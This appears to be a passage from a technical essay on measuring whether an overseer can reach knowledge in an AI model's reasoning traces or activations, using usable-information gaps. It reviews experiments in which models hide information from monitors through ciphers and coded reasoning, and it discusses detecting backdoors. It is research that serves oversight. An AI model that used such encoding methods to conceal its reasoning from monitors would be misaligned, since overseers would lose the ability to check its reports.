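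A random string has high entropy and very low epiplexity, because a program that gives every string the same probability is short. A string that keeps repeating 01 has little of either. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 updates by a fixed rule. Under one rule the model quickly learned all there was to learn, and under another it made no progress. Under a third it kept improving throughout training, and only that rule's data had high epiplexity.

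Finzi and colleagues object that V-entropy limits the time a predictor takes to run but ignores the time needed to find it. In their own measure, a program that uses a trained network must either store the weights, which makes it longer, or repeat the training as it runs, which uses up its time. This rules out many networks that no one has enough compute to train. The measure still allows a program to store a short secret, such as a 256-bit key. The key adds only 256 bits to the program's length, which 256 correct answers to balanced yes-or-no questions offset.

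A limit on length can also break optional ignorance. Let V contain all programs up to a certain length, and let the signal always be the same long table giving the base rates of thousands of possible answers. A short program can copy its probabilities from the table, but a program that returns them without the signal has to store them and may exceed the limit. The signal would then have positive usable information even though it never varies.

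Epiplexity does not measure accessibility, because it describes a dataset and, as Finzi and colleagues emphasise, is indifferent to whether the structure matters for any particular task. They also define a conditional version, the length of the best program for predicting Y from Z. It names a target but still doesn't show how well the signal answers the question. Consider ten million balanced yes-or-no questions of three kinds:

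| How the answer depends on the signal | Conditional epiplexity | Usable information per question |
|---|---|---|
| It is the signal's first bit | A few hundred bits | 1 bit |
| It follows by a rule whose shortest fast program has 1 million bits | About 1 million bits | 1 bit |
| It is an unrelated coin flip | A few hundred bits | 0 bits |

The signal's first bit and the coin flip have about the same epiplexity, although the first bit is fully accessible and the coin flip is not accessible at all.

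The conditional time-bounded entropy corresponds to V-entropy, but it depends on the number of questions. With only 100,000 questions, the million-bit program would add more bits than it saves, so P* would assign even odds and the rule-based answer would count as inaccessible. This is reasonable for an overseer who has to learn everything from the data at hand. For an overseer who already has relevant knowledge, Finzi and colleagues' framework can take a fixed string, such as an existing model, as given and not count its bits.

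### A smaller model fine-tuned on the task

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, measured how well Etsy product listings predict whether an AI agent, GPT-5-mini, would select a product. Since they could not train GPT-5-mini, they fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict the decision with and without the listing. Listings from before ChatGPT's release carried 0.645 bits of usable information out of a possible 1, and later listings carried 0.143 bits more. The rise was also significant when they fine-tuned models from other developers. A small trusted model, fine-tuned to predict Y from Z, could represent an overseer in the same way.

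The family here is the set of all possible settings of the network's weights. Frey and Ethayarajh note that it allows optional ignorance as long as no parameters are frozen. But training a network of this size is not guaranteed to find the best setting, so they have to assume that it did. Pretraining does not change the family, which contains both the pretrained network and a random one, but it strongly affects which member training finds. Finzi and colleagues mention the option of defining the family as all the networks that a given training procedure can reach. That is closer to what an experiment measures, but such a family might not contain the constant predictors that optional ignorance requires.

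Fine-tuning can also teach a network a code that the overseer does not know. Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on between 2,000 and 6,000 reasoning traces written in a substitution cipher. Its advantage over other models in recovering a secret from such traces grew with the number of traces it was trained on. A stand-in that learns from thousands of correct answers may therefore count information as accessible when an overseer without those answers could never read it. Conversely, if the stand-in is a small network that has to answer at once, it may miss what a person could work out on paper in an hour.

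### A prompted model

Most of Anwar and colleagues' readers were models prompted without further training. Each reader received a question, either alone or with another model's reasoning trace, and had to answer immediately. This method needs correct answers only for scoring. Strictly speaking, though, a fixed model with a fixed prompt is a family with one member. The family has no other predictor that ignores the trace, so if a trace misleads the model, the usable information can be negative.

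Widening the family to all prompts up to some length gives a definite, finite set. Optional ignorance then requires a prompt that makes the model disregard the trace completely, but models do not reliably follow such instructions. Finding the best prompt also requires searching an enormous number of texts. Anwar and colleagues used one prompt for each condition, so apart from sampling error, each utility they report is a lower bound on the maximum utility in their definition.

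The result also depends on how long the reader reasons and which model it is based on. In one task, a model kept track of a coin while writing "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. When the experimenters made readers reason for longer, the readers extracted more from the model's traces and worked out the code more often. In the cipher experiment, readers based on GPT-4.1 did better against the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 than readers based on the newer GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may share habits, or that the newer models have stricter guardrails. If guardrails were the cause, the measurement counted unwillingness to decode as inability.

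### A person with a time budget and tools

V_O is usually meant to represent a person or team, but this family is the hardest to define. Frey and Ethayarajh treat people as a predictor family, specify that it covers what people in the aggregate could do, and state that human learners satisfy optional ignorance. What people could do includes a great deal, since someone with written instructions and an hour can carry out any procedure of 3,600 steps at one step per second. If they also have a computer, the family includes every program the computer can finish in that hour, so the person's tools may matter more than their own abilities.

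The instructions matter just as much. A reader who knows to take the first letter of each sentence can decode an acrostic in a minute. If the family includes every possible instruction, the hidden message therefore counts as accessible even to readers who don't know it exists. This is the same problem as with the private key, except that decoding here takes almost no computation. One remedy is to admit only the instructions that the overseer already has or could devise within its budget. That is closer to what "reach" means, but nobody can list every instruction a team might devise.

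In practice, researchers can only sample what people do. Frey and Ethayarajh asked online respondents to select or pass on Etsy listings, and to estimate the probability that another person with the listing could recover their choice. Listings from after ChatGPT's release had 0.015 bits less human-usable information than earlier ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.044 bits less to 0.014 bits more. They relied on self-reports because V-entropy concerns the best achievable prediction and people know more about themselves than outsiders do. But such reports measure how predictable people believe they are, which may differ from how well anyone can predict them. If the signal misleads people, tests of their actual predictions understate how well the best member of the family can predict.

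### May the overseer run the model's own later layers?

Suppose Z is the activations halfway through a network, and the second half, g, turns them into the output g(Z). An overseer who has the weights can run g. Perhaps the hardest choice in the definition is whether V_O should include predictors that apply g first.

If the overseer is allowed to run the rest of the model, everything that the model's output reveals counts as accessible from Z. Suppose the halfway activations are a random bit K together with Y xor K, and the second half outputs Y. A logistic overseer gets 0 bits from these activations, but it gets 1 bit if it can also run the second half. With a language model, the overseer can also add its own questions, so anything that some question would bring out counts as accessible. In the extreme case, V_O contains all of V_M, the model's own family, and the definition can no longer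 identify facts that the model can use and the overseer cannot. For example, in Anwar and colleagues' experiments, the measured difference between the two agents was about zero when the same trained model wrote the coded reasoning and acted as the overseer. Their method therefore relies on a reader of similar ability that does not know the code.

Excluding g also has a drawback. An overseer who can run the whole model can also run half of it, so a family without g represents a weaker overseer than the real one. The definition could then classify a fact as out of reach even though it appears explicitly in the model's next output.

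Running the later layers unchanged would not always help the overseer. In the diamond example, the second half of the model converts its internal state into predicted camera footage, and the doctored footage shows a diamond. Suppose the halfway activations contain two random bits A and B, Y = A xor B indicates tampering, and the output is always "diamond visible". The output then has 0 bits of information about Y, but the model may compute A xor B in some layer to predict the footage. An overseer who runs the model up to that layer and applies a logistic predictor to its activations gets the full 1 bit. The benefit of running the layers in this case comes from being able to choose which layer to read, and an overseer who receives the activations of every layer can already do that.

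An overseer with the weights could also retrain the later layers. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) studied a related case with probes, small classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. They argue that a probe meant to measure how much a component could extract should have exactly the same design as that component. Their probe copied the attention head, the part of a language model that combines information from different words, and learned to recover a sentence's syntax tree. They estimated that English sentences contain an average of 31.2 bits of information about their trees. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from the model BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa. A narrower probe, in which two of the head's weight matrices had to be equal, recovered at most 23 bits.

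BERT's attention heads, with their weights unchanged, did not produce anything closely resembling syntax trees. Pimentel and colleagues therefore distinguish what a component could extract from what it does use. They leave open whether BERT uses syntactic information, perhaps spread over several heads. For oversight, a predictor family that contains the model's layers with any weights measures what such layers could learn to extract, which may be far more than the model itself extracts from its activations.

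Alternatively, V_O can remain the overseer's own abilities, with the run treated as a second signal, R = g(Z). The chain rule then splits the total into I_{V_O}(Z → Y | X), which is what the overseer can read from the activations unaided, and I_{V_O}(R → Y | X, Z), which is what the model's further computation adds. In the example with K and Y xor K, the two terms are 0 bits and 1 bit. This also keeps frozen layers, which can break optional ignorance, out of the family, as Hewitt and colleagues pointed out. Someone still has to decide how many runs the overseer may make, because each new question to the model produces another signal. But the split shows how much the model contributes, which a larger V_O would hide.

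### Simple, complex and graded families

Researchers who use probes have long disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. Some think probes should be linear, a view Pimentel and colleagues trace to the idea that a network's purpose is to make information linearly separable for its last layer. Others reply that earlier layers may encode information in other forms, and want probes complex enough to extract all of it. However, a probe with no limit on its power could extract as much about any property from a language model's representation of a sentence as from the sentence itself, so probing would reveal nothing about the model's processing. Advocates of simple probes add that a powerful probe may learn to solve the task on its own.

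This last concern is less serious for oversight. If the overseer can solve the task from X alone, the signal adds nothing under the conditional measure. If the overseer can solve the task only with the signal's help, then the signal has brought it within reach, even if the overseer does much of the work of solving it.

Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid saying which family is correct. They treat V as a hypothesis about how a representation relates to a property, and hold that researchers should choose its form for "theory-external reasons". In oversight, that reason is what the overseer can do, so the hypothesis can be tested. One could give real overseers the signal for questions with known answers and compare their log loss with that of the best predictor found in V_O. If the overseers regularly do better, the family is too small or the search missed its best member. If they do worse,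 the family is too large or the overseers use the signal poorly, and the comparison alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

Some probing researchers prefer to report results for a range of probes, from simple to complex. The same approach works for V_O, but it should track decreases in usable information as well as increases, because a more capable overseer may gain less from a signal. For example, the exclusive-or of two bits that the overseer already has is worth 1 bit to a logistic overseer but nothing to one who can use a product term, because that overseer can already compute it.

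Two families can bracket an overseer whose abilities are not fully known. The smaller contains only predictors that the overseer can certainly use, and the larger contains every predictor that it might be able to use. Since enlarging a family never raises its V-entropy, the overseer's V-entropy given X and Z must lie between theirs. Suppose a model encrypts an answer that is equally likely to be yes or no, using a fresh random key each time. Both bounds can then be 1 bit, even if the larger family contains every algorithm that a real computer could finish, which puts the answer out of the overseer's reach. If the model always uses the same private key, the smaller family gives 1 bit and the larger gives 0, so whether the overseer can reach the answer depends on whether it could discover the key.

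## Comparing what the overseer and the model can extract

Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely, and an overseer gets 0 bits of usable information about the answer from a model's notes, so I_{V_O}(Z → Y | X) = 0. The notes may be in a shorthand that the model reads perfectly, in which case the model has an answer that the overseer cannot reach. Or they may be random, in which case nobody can get an answer from them. The model's own usable information separates the two cases, because it is 1 bit for the shorthand and 0 for the random notes. Knowledge is inaccessible to the overseer only if the model can use it and the overseer cannot, so the definition must measure usable information for both.

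### The usable-information gap

Anwar and colleagues subtract one number from the other. They want to detect steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text, so they call the result the steganographic gap. The same subtraction works for any signal and gives the usable-information gap:

Δ(Z) = I_{V_M}(Z → Y | X) − I_{V_O}(Z → Y | X).

Both agents start from the same X, answer the same question and are judged by the same measure of success. Because the definition uses generalised V-information, the gap is in the units of the chosen utility, such as bits under log loss or percentage points under accuracy. In the example, it is 1 bit for the shorthand and 0 for the random notes. It would also be 0 for notes in plain English, which both agents can read.

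Dividing by the model's share gives the normalised gap:

Δ(Z) / I_{V_M}(Z → Y | X) = 1 − I_{V_O}(Z → Y | X) / I_{V_M}(Z → Y | X).

If the model gains 0.8 bits from a signal and the overseer gains 0.2, the gap is 0.6 bits and the normalised gap is 0.75. The normalised gap has no minimum, but it has a maximum of 1, which it reaches when the overseer gains nothing. It is undefined when the model gains nothing, so Anwar and colleagues chose tasks on which reasoning traces are known to help.

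### What different readers got from the same traces

In their clearest experiment, Anwar and colleagues used 400 problems about coin flips. Each problem gave the coin's starting side and up to eight flips, described only as landing on the same side as before or on the other side. The reader had to name the final side. The readers were three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Version A wrote ordinary reasoning traces, version B's traces contained some terms that an outsider would not know, and version C's contained more of them. They measured how many percentage points of accuracy each reader gained from seeing a trace.

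| Writer of the trace | Other reader | Writer's gain | Other reader's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 52 | 4 | 0.92 |
| B | A | 50 | 15 | 0.70 |
| C | B | 52 | 37 | 0.29 |
| A | A | 35 | 34 | 0.01 |

When the same version played both roles, the normalised gap was about 0, and small differences such as 35 points versus 34 can only come from random variation in the answers. A gap near 0 does not mean that a trace is useful, since A gained less from its own ordinary traces than B and C gained from theirs.

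The number of terms a reader does not know does not reliably predict the gap. A lacked two of the terms in B's traces and B lacked two of the terms in C's, yet the normalised gaps were 0.70 and 0.29 respectively, probably because B already knew half of C's terms while A knew none of B's. Anwar and colleagues conclude that a reader's strength has to be measured. They also had another model rewrite C's traces in ordinary terms. A's gain rose from 4 points to 48 and C's stayed at 51, so the original traces already contained the information and only its form had kept A from using it.

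The readers in the table had to answer at once. Giving readers extra time to reason, which helped them decode B's traces, also shrank the gap for both Qwen2.5-3B and the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Part of the improvement may not come from the trace, because eight flips are easy to track without it. The experimenters told readers not to solve the problem from scratch, but a stricter test would also give readers the same thinking time without the trace and subtract their accuracy in that condition.

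The gap also depends on the question. Qwen2.5-14B read solution traces for 1,320 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, once in full and once with every word unreadable but the numerals intact. The full traces raised accuracy at predicting the answer by 58.4 points and the damaged ones by 57.7, a gap of under 1 point. The experimenters had also planted a remark about being under evaluation in about half of the traces. The full traces raised accuracy at detecting that remark by 45.2 points and the damaged ones by 0.4, a gap of about 45 points. When the experimenters wrote the numbers out as words before making the words unreadable, the damaged traces no longer helped predict the answer, and the gap for that question rose to 59 points.

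Ordinary training could produce similar differences between questions. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that training shapes a model's reasoning to help it produce high-reward outputs. This training need not preserve distinctions that matter only to someone monitoring the model. A trace might then show clearly how a model solved a programming task but not whether it noticed that its solution breaks a rule.

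The gap also depends on X, the information the two agents already have. Suppose that only the model can read a certain bit S in the signal, and that Y = S xor W, where W is another fact that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If X leaves out W, S is useless to both agents and the gap is 0. If X includes W, the model gains a full bit and the overseer gains nothing. Anwar and colleagues prove a general version of this. They also prove that no finite list of questions detects all hidden content, because for any such list, some signal has a gap of zero on every question in the list and a positive gap on a question outside it. Adding questions to a list never makes it detect less hidden content.

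### Why the gap does not rank knowledge

The gap can be negative even when the overseer has less information than the model. Suppose a signal reduces a weak overseer's loss from 1 bit to 0.4 and a strong model's from 0.2 to 0.1. The overseer gains 0.6 bits and the model 0.1, so the gap is −0.5 bits and the normalised gap is −5, although the overseer's loss is still higher than the model's.

The reason becomes clear if one defines the model's lead over the overseer before and after they see the signal:

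starting lead = H_{V_O}(Y | X) − H_{V_M}(Y | X)

final lead = H_{V_O}(Y | X, Z) − H_{V_M}(Y | X, Z)

Rearranging the definition of the gap then gives

Δ(Z) = final lead − starting lead.

The gap is how much the signal widens the model's lead over the overseer. In the example, the lead shrinks from 0.8 bits to 0.3. A weaker agent has more left to learn, so even a perfectly clear signal can help it more than it helps a stronger one.

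Anwar and colleagues measured such negative gaps when Qwen2.5-14B wrote readable traces and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B read them. They used GSM8K, the coin problems, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro on mathematics, business, chemistry and physics. The next table gives each reader's accuracy without and with the trace, and the leads and gaps in percentage points.

| Task | Larger reader | Smaller reader | Starting lead | Final lead | Gap |
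|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32.3% → 91.2% | 14.8% → 92.7% | 17.5 | −1.5 | −19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.7% → 70.6% | 30.3% → 62.4% | 13.4 | 8.2 | −5 |
| Coin flips | 51.4% → 100% | 51.1% → 97.5% | 0.3 | 2.5 | 2 |

On MMLU-Pro, the gap is negative even though the larger reader still finishes 8 points ahead. On GSM8K, the smaller reader finishes slightly ahead, perhaps because either reader only has to copy the answer from a worked solution. The smaller reader received traces with the numbers written out in words, while the larger one received the original traces, so the comparison isn't exact. But this difference can't explain the negative gaps, because the larger reader gained about as much from either version.

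Normalising can exaggerate the effect. In another experiment, two versions of Qwen2.5-7B predicted decisions on loan applications from summaries that one of them had written. Both reached the same 88% accuracy with the summaries, but the normalised gap was −1 because the summaries had raised the writer's accuracy by only 11 points and the other model's by about twice as much.

On the coin problems, both readers started close to chance, and the gap agrees with the final lead. More generally, usable information ranks readers correctly when they start from the same point. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* compares four language models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Without the sentences, each model could only learn how common each label was, so all four started from much the same point. BART-base extracted the most usable information, followed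 by BERT-base, DistilBERT and GPT2-small, and their accuracies came in the same order. An overseer and a model rarely start from the same point, because X usually contains the question and the stronger of the two can often work out part of the answer unaided.

Comparing the final losses of the overseer and the model shows which predicts better once both have seen the signal. Xu and colleagues proved that enlarging a family never raises its V-entropy, so the final lead cannot be negative if V_M contains V_O. The gap can be negative even then. For example, if the signal is the exclusive-or of two bits that a logistic overseer already has, and the model can compute it unaided, the gap is −1 bit. The final lead is correctly 0, because both can now predict the answer.

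A positive final lead does not show that the signal contains anything the overseer has missed, because the final lead measures how much better the model can answer the question, wherever that ability comes from. If the signal is a blank page, for example, the final lead equals the starting lead, which can be large. The gap is therefore more useful for checking whether something is hidden in a particular trace, and the final lead for checking whether the overseer has caught up with the model. Readers can compute either from the same four losses if a study reports them all.

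The choice of measure can decide the result when Z is a model's activations. Suppose X includes the model's whole input. If V_M contains the model's own computation, the model can work out Z from X, so Z adds nothing for it. The gap is then zero or negative, however little of the activations the overseer understands. But the final lead is positive for the doctor who has the scan and can't read the model's activations, so the tumour correctly counts as out of the doctor's reach. For reasoning traces, Anwar and colleagues avoid this problem by usually limiting readers' answers to ten tokens (words or pieces of words). The model that wrote the trace then has no room to redo its reasoning, so its own trace can help it.

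### Hidden content or a weaker reader

A positive gap can arise even when no one has hidden anything, as Anwar and colleagues concede with an example. Let Y be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Z be Y plus noise from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. An agent that answers 1 whenever Z is above 1/2 is right 69% of the time, while an agent that can only answer 1 is right 50% of the time. The gap is 19 percentage points, although Z is only a noisy measurement of Y.

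Ordinary reasoning traces can be hard for weak readers in the same way. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They showed increasingly long portions of each trace to two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. They used only problems that all the large models had solved, so the small models faced the same problems for every large model's traces.

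Traces from more accurate models tended to help the small readers less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its traces ranked eleventh for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception, as it was among the most accurate models and its traces ranked first. Developers train such models mainly to get the final answer right, and Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a strong model may skip steps that a weaker reader needs. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) also found that strong readers recovered nearly all the benefit from one frontier model's highly compressed traces, while weaker readers recovered less.

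The cause of the gap doesn't affect the definition of what an overseer can reach, but it does affect what to do next. An overseer who cannot follow a trace fails to learn the answer whether the model concealed it or skipped some steps. Someone who believes the overseer is too weak might use a stronger one or ask the model for more detail. Neither remedy is safe if the model is hiding something, since it could hide the same thing from the stronger overseer and leave it out of the longer explanation.

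Anwar and colleagues propose measuring the gap with several readers of different ability. If the gap disappears with a more capable reader, the original reader was probably too weak, and if it persists with capable readers, hidden content becomes more likely. A second weak reader would add little, since Roytburg and colleagues found that their two small models ranked the 12 sources of traces in nearly the same order.

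This test can mislead in both directions. A strong reader may close the gap by working out a hidden message, so the absence of a gap does not prove that the trace contained no hidden message. The gap may also persist for reasons unrelated to hiding. At one stage of the cipher experiment, the writer gained 87 points from its traces, GPT-4.1 gained 78 and GPT-5 gained only 30. GPT-5's gain was smaller partly because it often returned an empty answer.

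This test is hardest to apply in the case that matters most for oversight, when the supervised model is stronger than every other available reader. The gap may then persist with all of them, and the test cannot distinguish concealment from difficulty. The proofs of Anwar and colleagues assume a reader that matches the model on everything except the hidden content. An overseer can check this assumption on traces known to hide nothing, where a reader that does worse than the model is too weak to serve as the comparison. An earlier version of the same model may be the closest match, though it will lack any honest skills the model has learned since.

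Because the gap changes with the reader, Anwar and colleagues also suggest fixing one reader as the standard. If the goal is for people to understand a model's reasoning, the natural standard is people, or models that approximate human comprehension. A signal would then count as steganographic if it carries decision-relevant information that people cannot get from it. Fixing the reader makes results from different studies comparable, but it does not resolve the ambiguity. A correct proof in advanced mathematics would have a positive gap for most people even if its author had tried to be clear.

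*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) already uses a human standard of this kind, based on the person who asked the question. Its legibility score reflects whether someone with that person's language skills could follow the trace. Its coverage score reflects whether someone with that person's expertise could get from the trace to the model's output without supplying any substantial step. A trace in a foreign language can therefore have full coverage and still be illegible. In practice, as Roytburg and colleagues note, an AI judge is used in place of the human. Neither score measures usable information, because a trace can be perfectly legible and still give the reader 0 bits about the model's answer.

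## Estimating usable information from labelled examples

The gap and the final lead are calculated from the same four V-entropies, two for the overseer and two for the model. Nobody can compute these exactly outside small cases such as the exclusive-or, so researchers estimate them from examples that each contain what the overseer has (X), the signal (Z) and the true answer (Y). We assume for now that someone can supply the true answers.

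### Training with and without the signal

The usual procedure trains two predictors from the same family to minimise log loss. One receives X and Z, and the other receives X with a blank in place of Z. The researcher measures both losses on held-out examples from the same distribution. The estimate is the loss without Z minus the loss with Z. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* gives this procedure as an algorithm for language models, which requires two fine-tuning runs.

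The examples must be held out because a predictor that memorises its training data can reach a loss near zero on that data even when the signal is noise. Log loss shows this kind of overfitting early. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, who devised the algorithm, trained four language models for ten passes through a set of sentence pairs. By the tenth pass the estimated information was at its lowest for all four, although accuracy had slipped only slightly from its peak, because the models started giving the right answers less probability well before they started choosing wrong ones.

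Training may also fail to find the best predictor in the family. On average, a trained predictor's held-out loss can't be lower than the V-entropy, but it can be higher. Excess loss raises the estimate if it comes from the predictor without the signal, and lowers it if it comes from the predictor with the signal. Suppose the true V-entropies are 0.6 bits without the signal and 0.5 with it, so the signal adds 0.1 bits of usable information. If only the predictor without the signal falls short, with a loss of 0.7 bits, the estimate is 0.2 bits. If only the predictor with the signal falls short, with a loss of 0.6 bits, the estimate is 0. When there is no X, the predictor without the signal is easy to train because it only has to learn how common each answer is. When X is a long document, it may be as hard to train as the predictor with the signal.

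Estimates close to zero therefore mean little. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024), which proposes tests for flaws in datasets, treats anything below 0.01 bits as no information.

### How many examples are enough

Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a slightly different estimate, which fits the best predictors to N examples and measures their losses on those same examples. If every log-probability in the family lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ

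|estimate − true V-information| ≤ 4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

The second term is the error from having a finite sample. R is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit noise. Calculating it involves marking each example +1 or −1 by coin toss, finding the predictor in the family whose log-probabilities on the true answers best match the marks, and averaging the quality of that match over many rounds of tosses. R is larger for a very flexible family, which can match almost any pattern of marks, than for a rigid one, which can hardly match random marks. For many families R shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

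Xu and colleagues work out the bound for predictors that return a bell curve with variance 1, centred on a linear function of the signal whose coefficients have a norm of at most 1. If the signal's norm is at most k_z and the target's at most k_y, the error is at most

M/√(4N) × (1 + 4√(2 ln(1/δ))), where M = (k_z + k_y)² + ln 2π.

With both norms bounded by 1, M is 5.84. Setting δ to 0.05 gives a guarantee that holds with 90% probability. The error is then at most about 0.32 nats with 10,000 examples and 0.03 nats with a million. The published proof seems to drop a factor of 4, since the general theorem multiplies the complexity term by 4 and the corollary does not. Restoring it raises the bounds to 0.40 and 0.04 nats.

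In this setting, the error bound is loose even with 10,000 examples. The log loss of these predictors is half the squared error plus a constant, and a target with norm at most 1 has a variance of at most 1, so the V-information can't exceed 0.5 nats. The bound allows an error of 0.32, which is most of that range. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many examples.

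That result is for linear predictors, and the bound can be useless for richer families. For yes-or-no questions, log-probabilities lie between −B and 0. If a family can match any pattern of marks on the N examples, R is about B/2 and the bound's first term alone is 2B, although the V-information can't exceed B. This happens with a large neural network that can memorise its whole training set, and with the set of all programs that a person with a computer could run in an hour.

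The bound describes the worst case, and estimates are often more accurate than it guarantees. In one simulation with ten-dimensional variables, Xu and colleagues used a simple Gaussian family and needed only about 100 samples to recover which variables depended directly on which. Held-out testing also gives a much smaller margin of error than the bound, though for a narrower claim. Using about 20,000 held-out Etsy listings, Frey and Ethayarajh estimated a 0.143-bit rise in the listings' information, with a standard error of 0.015 bits. That error covers chance variation in the test listings, but not the possibility that training missed better settings of the same network.

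When an overseer has a rich family, a good result is stronger evidence than a bad one. If a trained predictor answers well from X and Z on new examples, the family can do at least that well. A bad result may mean that the information is out of the family's reach, but it may also mean that the researchers had too few examples or trained the predictor poorly.

### Conditional probing

In an early example from 2021, Hewitt and colleagues measured how much information about a word's properties the layers of two language models, ELMo and RoBERTa, add to the word itself. The models are now of historical interest, but the design applies directly to oversight. X is a representation of a word that ignores its context, Z is a later layer's representation of the same word in its sentence, and Y is a property such as part of speech. One probe receives X and Z side by side, and the other receives X and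 a string of zeros as long as Z. Both probes are linear functions whose outputs are converted to probabilities, and the difference in their losses estimates I_V(Z → Y | X).

Researchers used to train one probe on Z alone and another on X alone, and compare them. The table gives both results for ELMo, in bits.

| Property | Layer 1, separate probes | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, separate probes | Layer 2, conditional |
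|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, layer 2 rises from 0.16 to 0.20 bits once the word itself is conditioned on, and its deficit against layer 1 halves. The definitions explain the change. Separate probes estimate H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | Z), and conditional probing estimates H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, Z). Subtracting the first from the second leaves

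H_V(Y | Z) − H_V(Y | X, Z) = I_V(X → Y | Z),

which is what the plain word still adds for someone who has the layer. This is 0.04 bits for layer 2 and 0.02 for layer 1. Layer 2 had lost more of what the word alone reveals, and the separate probes penalised it for that, although anyone who has the word doesn't need the layer to repeat it.

RoBERTa showed the same pattern over twelve layers. With separate probes, information about part of speech seemed to decay in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information not available from the word itself lasted much deeper into the network. Separate probes would have led an overseer who already has the input to underestimate how useful those layers were.

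The sentiment row gives a sense of the error in such figures. By optional ignorance, I_V(X → Y | Z) can't be negative, so a conditional figure should never be lower than the separate one. But for layer 1, the conditional figure is 0.17 and the separate one is 0.18.

### Recent uses

Since 2025, researchers have applied usable information outside probing. Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*, use it to judge the quality of medical images. Usable information suits this purpose because, unlike mutual information, it can rise when cleaning up a scan helps the person or program reading it.

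Lu and colleagues used simulated magnetic resonance images to compare V-information with a standard score, the probability that an observer rates a random positive case above a random negative one. The two generally moved together on yes-or-no tasks, but V-information still varied when the standard score was close to its maximum. An observer who ranks every pair correctly gets a perfect standard score whether it puts 60% or 99% on the right answers, but its log loss is 0.74 bits at 60% and 0.01 bits at 99%. This could matter for an overseer whose accuracy is already near 100%, since a signal can still make it more certain.

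*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) applies the conditional measure to monitoring a model's reasoning. It compares a monitor that reads the reasoning trace with one that reads only the output. Because computation can create usable information, the trace may be more useful to a limited monitor even if it contains less Shannon information about the answer. This argument is theoretical, and testing it in a particular case would require the same pair of trained predictors as before.

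### Facts with only one answer

All these estimates average over a distribution of questions, but some things an overseer wants to know are single questions that don't come from a distribution. Christiano's example is the weight of Neptune. Another example is whether a particular model has a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour.

Suppose an overseer asks a yes-or-no question about a model, and the true answer is "yes". The answer never varies, so the target has no entropy. If any predictor in the overseer's family ever returns "yes" with certainty, optional ignorance means the family also contains one that always does. That predictor's loss is 0 without any signal, so no signal can improve on it, and the V-information is 0 even if the activations contain the answer in plain English. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* notes that, in practice, training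 only on examples from one class would give a V-information of zero.

The definition is based on the best predictor in the family, chosen with hindsight, but the overseer may not know whether to use the predictor that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no". The private key raised the same problem.

One option is to treat the fact as one of many. A researcher could collect a thousand models, some with backdoors, and measure how well the overseer can tell from their activations which ones have them. A perfect overseer would score 1 bit if half of the models have backdoors, but only 0.08 bits if one in a hundred does. The score thus depends on the population as well as on the overseer. A good average is also little evidence that the overseer can read the model in question if that model stores the fact in an unusual way. For many one-off facts, there is no obvious population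 to choose.

### Rare disasters

A question can have two possible answers and still be almost settled in advance. If one case in a thousand is a disaster, the entropy of "is this a disaster?" is

0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.011 bits.

An overseer who spots every disaster therefore gets only 0.011 bits of usable information per case, barely above the level that Zhang and colleagues treat as zero, while one who spots none gets 0. A broader measure can hide this difference. If the overseer must also answer an unrelated balanced yes-or-no question about each case, the two answers together have an entropy of 1.011 bits. An overseer who answers the balanced question perfectly but never notices a disaster still gets 99% of that.

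Training makes matters worse when one answer is much more common than the other. Frey and Ethayarajh found that a fine-tuned model can then learn how common each answer is but little about how the answer depends on the listing. As a result, the predictor given the signal performs worse than the best one in its family, and the estimates become noisy.

They balanced the data by discarding examples of the more common answer until the two answers were equally frequent, which reduced 500,000 listings from each period to about 154,000 and 45,000. They also tried keeping all the examples and weighting the rarer answer more heavily in training. With their main prompt, and labels from a different model than in the main experiment, the estimated rise was 0.196 bits with weighting and 0.120 bits with balanced data. They preferred balancing because a predictor trained on weighted losses no longer minimises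 the loss that defines V-entropy.

Balancing changes what is measured, however. Suppose an alarm sounds for 90% of disasters and 1% of ordinary cases, and an overseer can use it perfectly. At the natural rate of one disaster per thousand cases, the alarm provides 0.0055 bits per case. In a balanced set, it provides 0.72 bits. The second figure reflects much better how well the alarm separates the two kinds of case, but it assumes that half of all cases are disasters.

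### Scoring single cases

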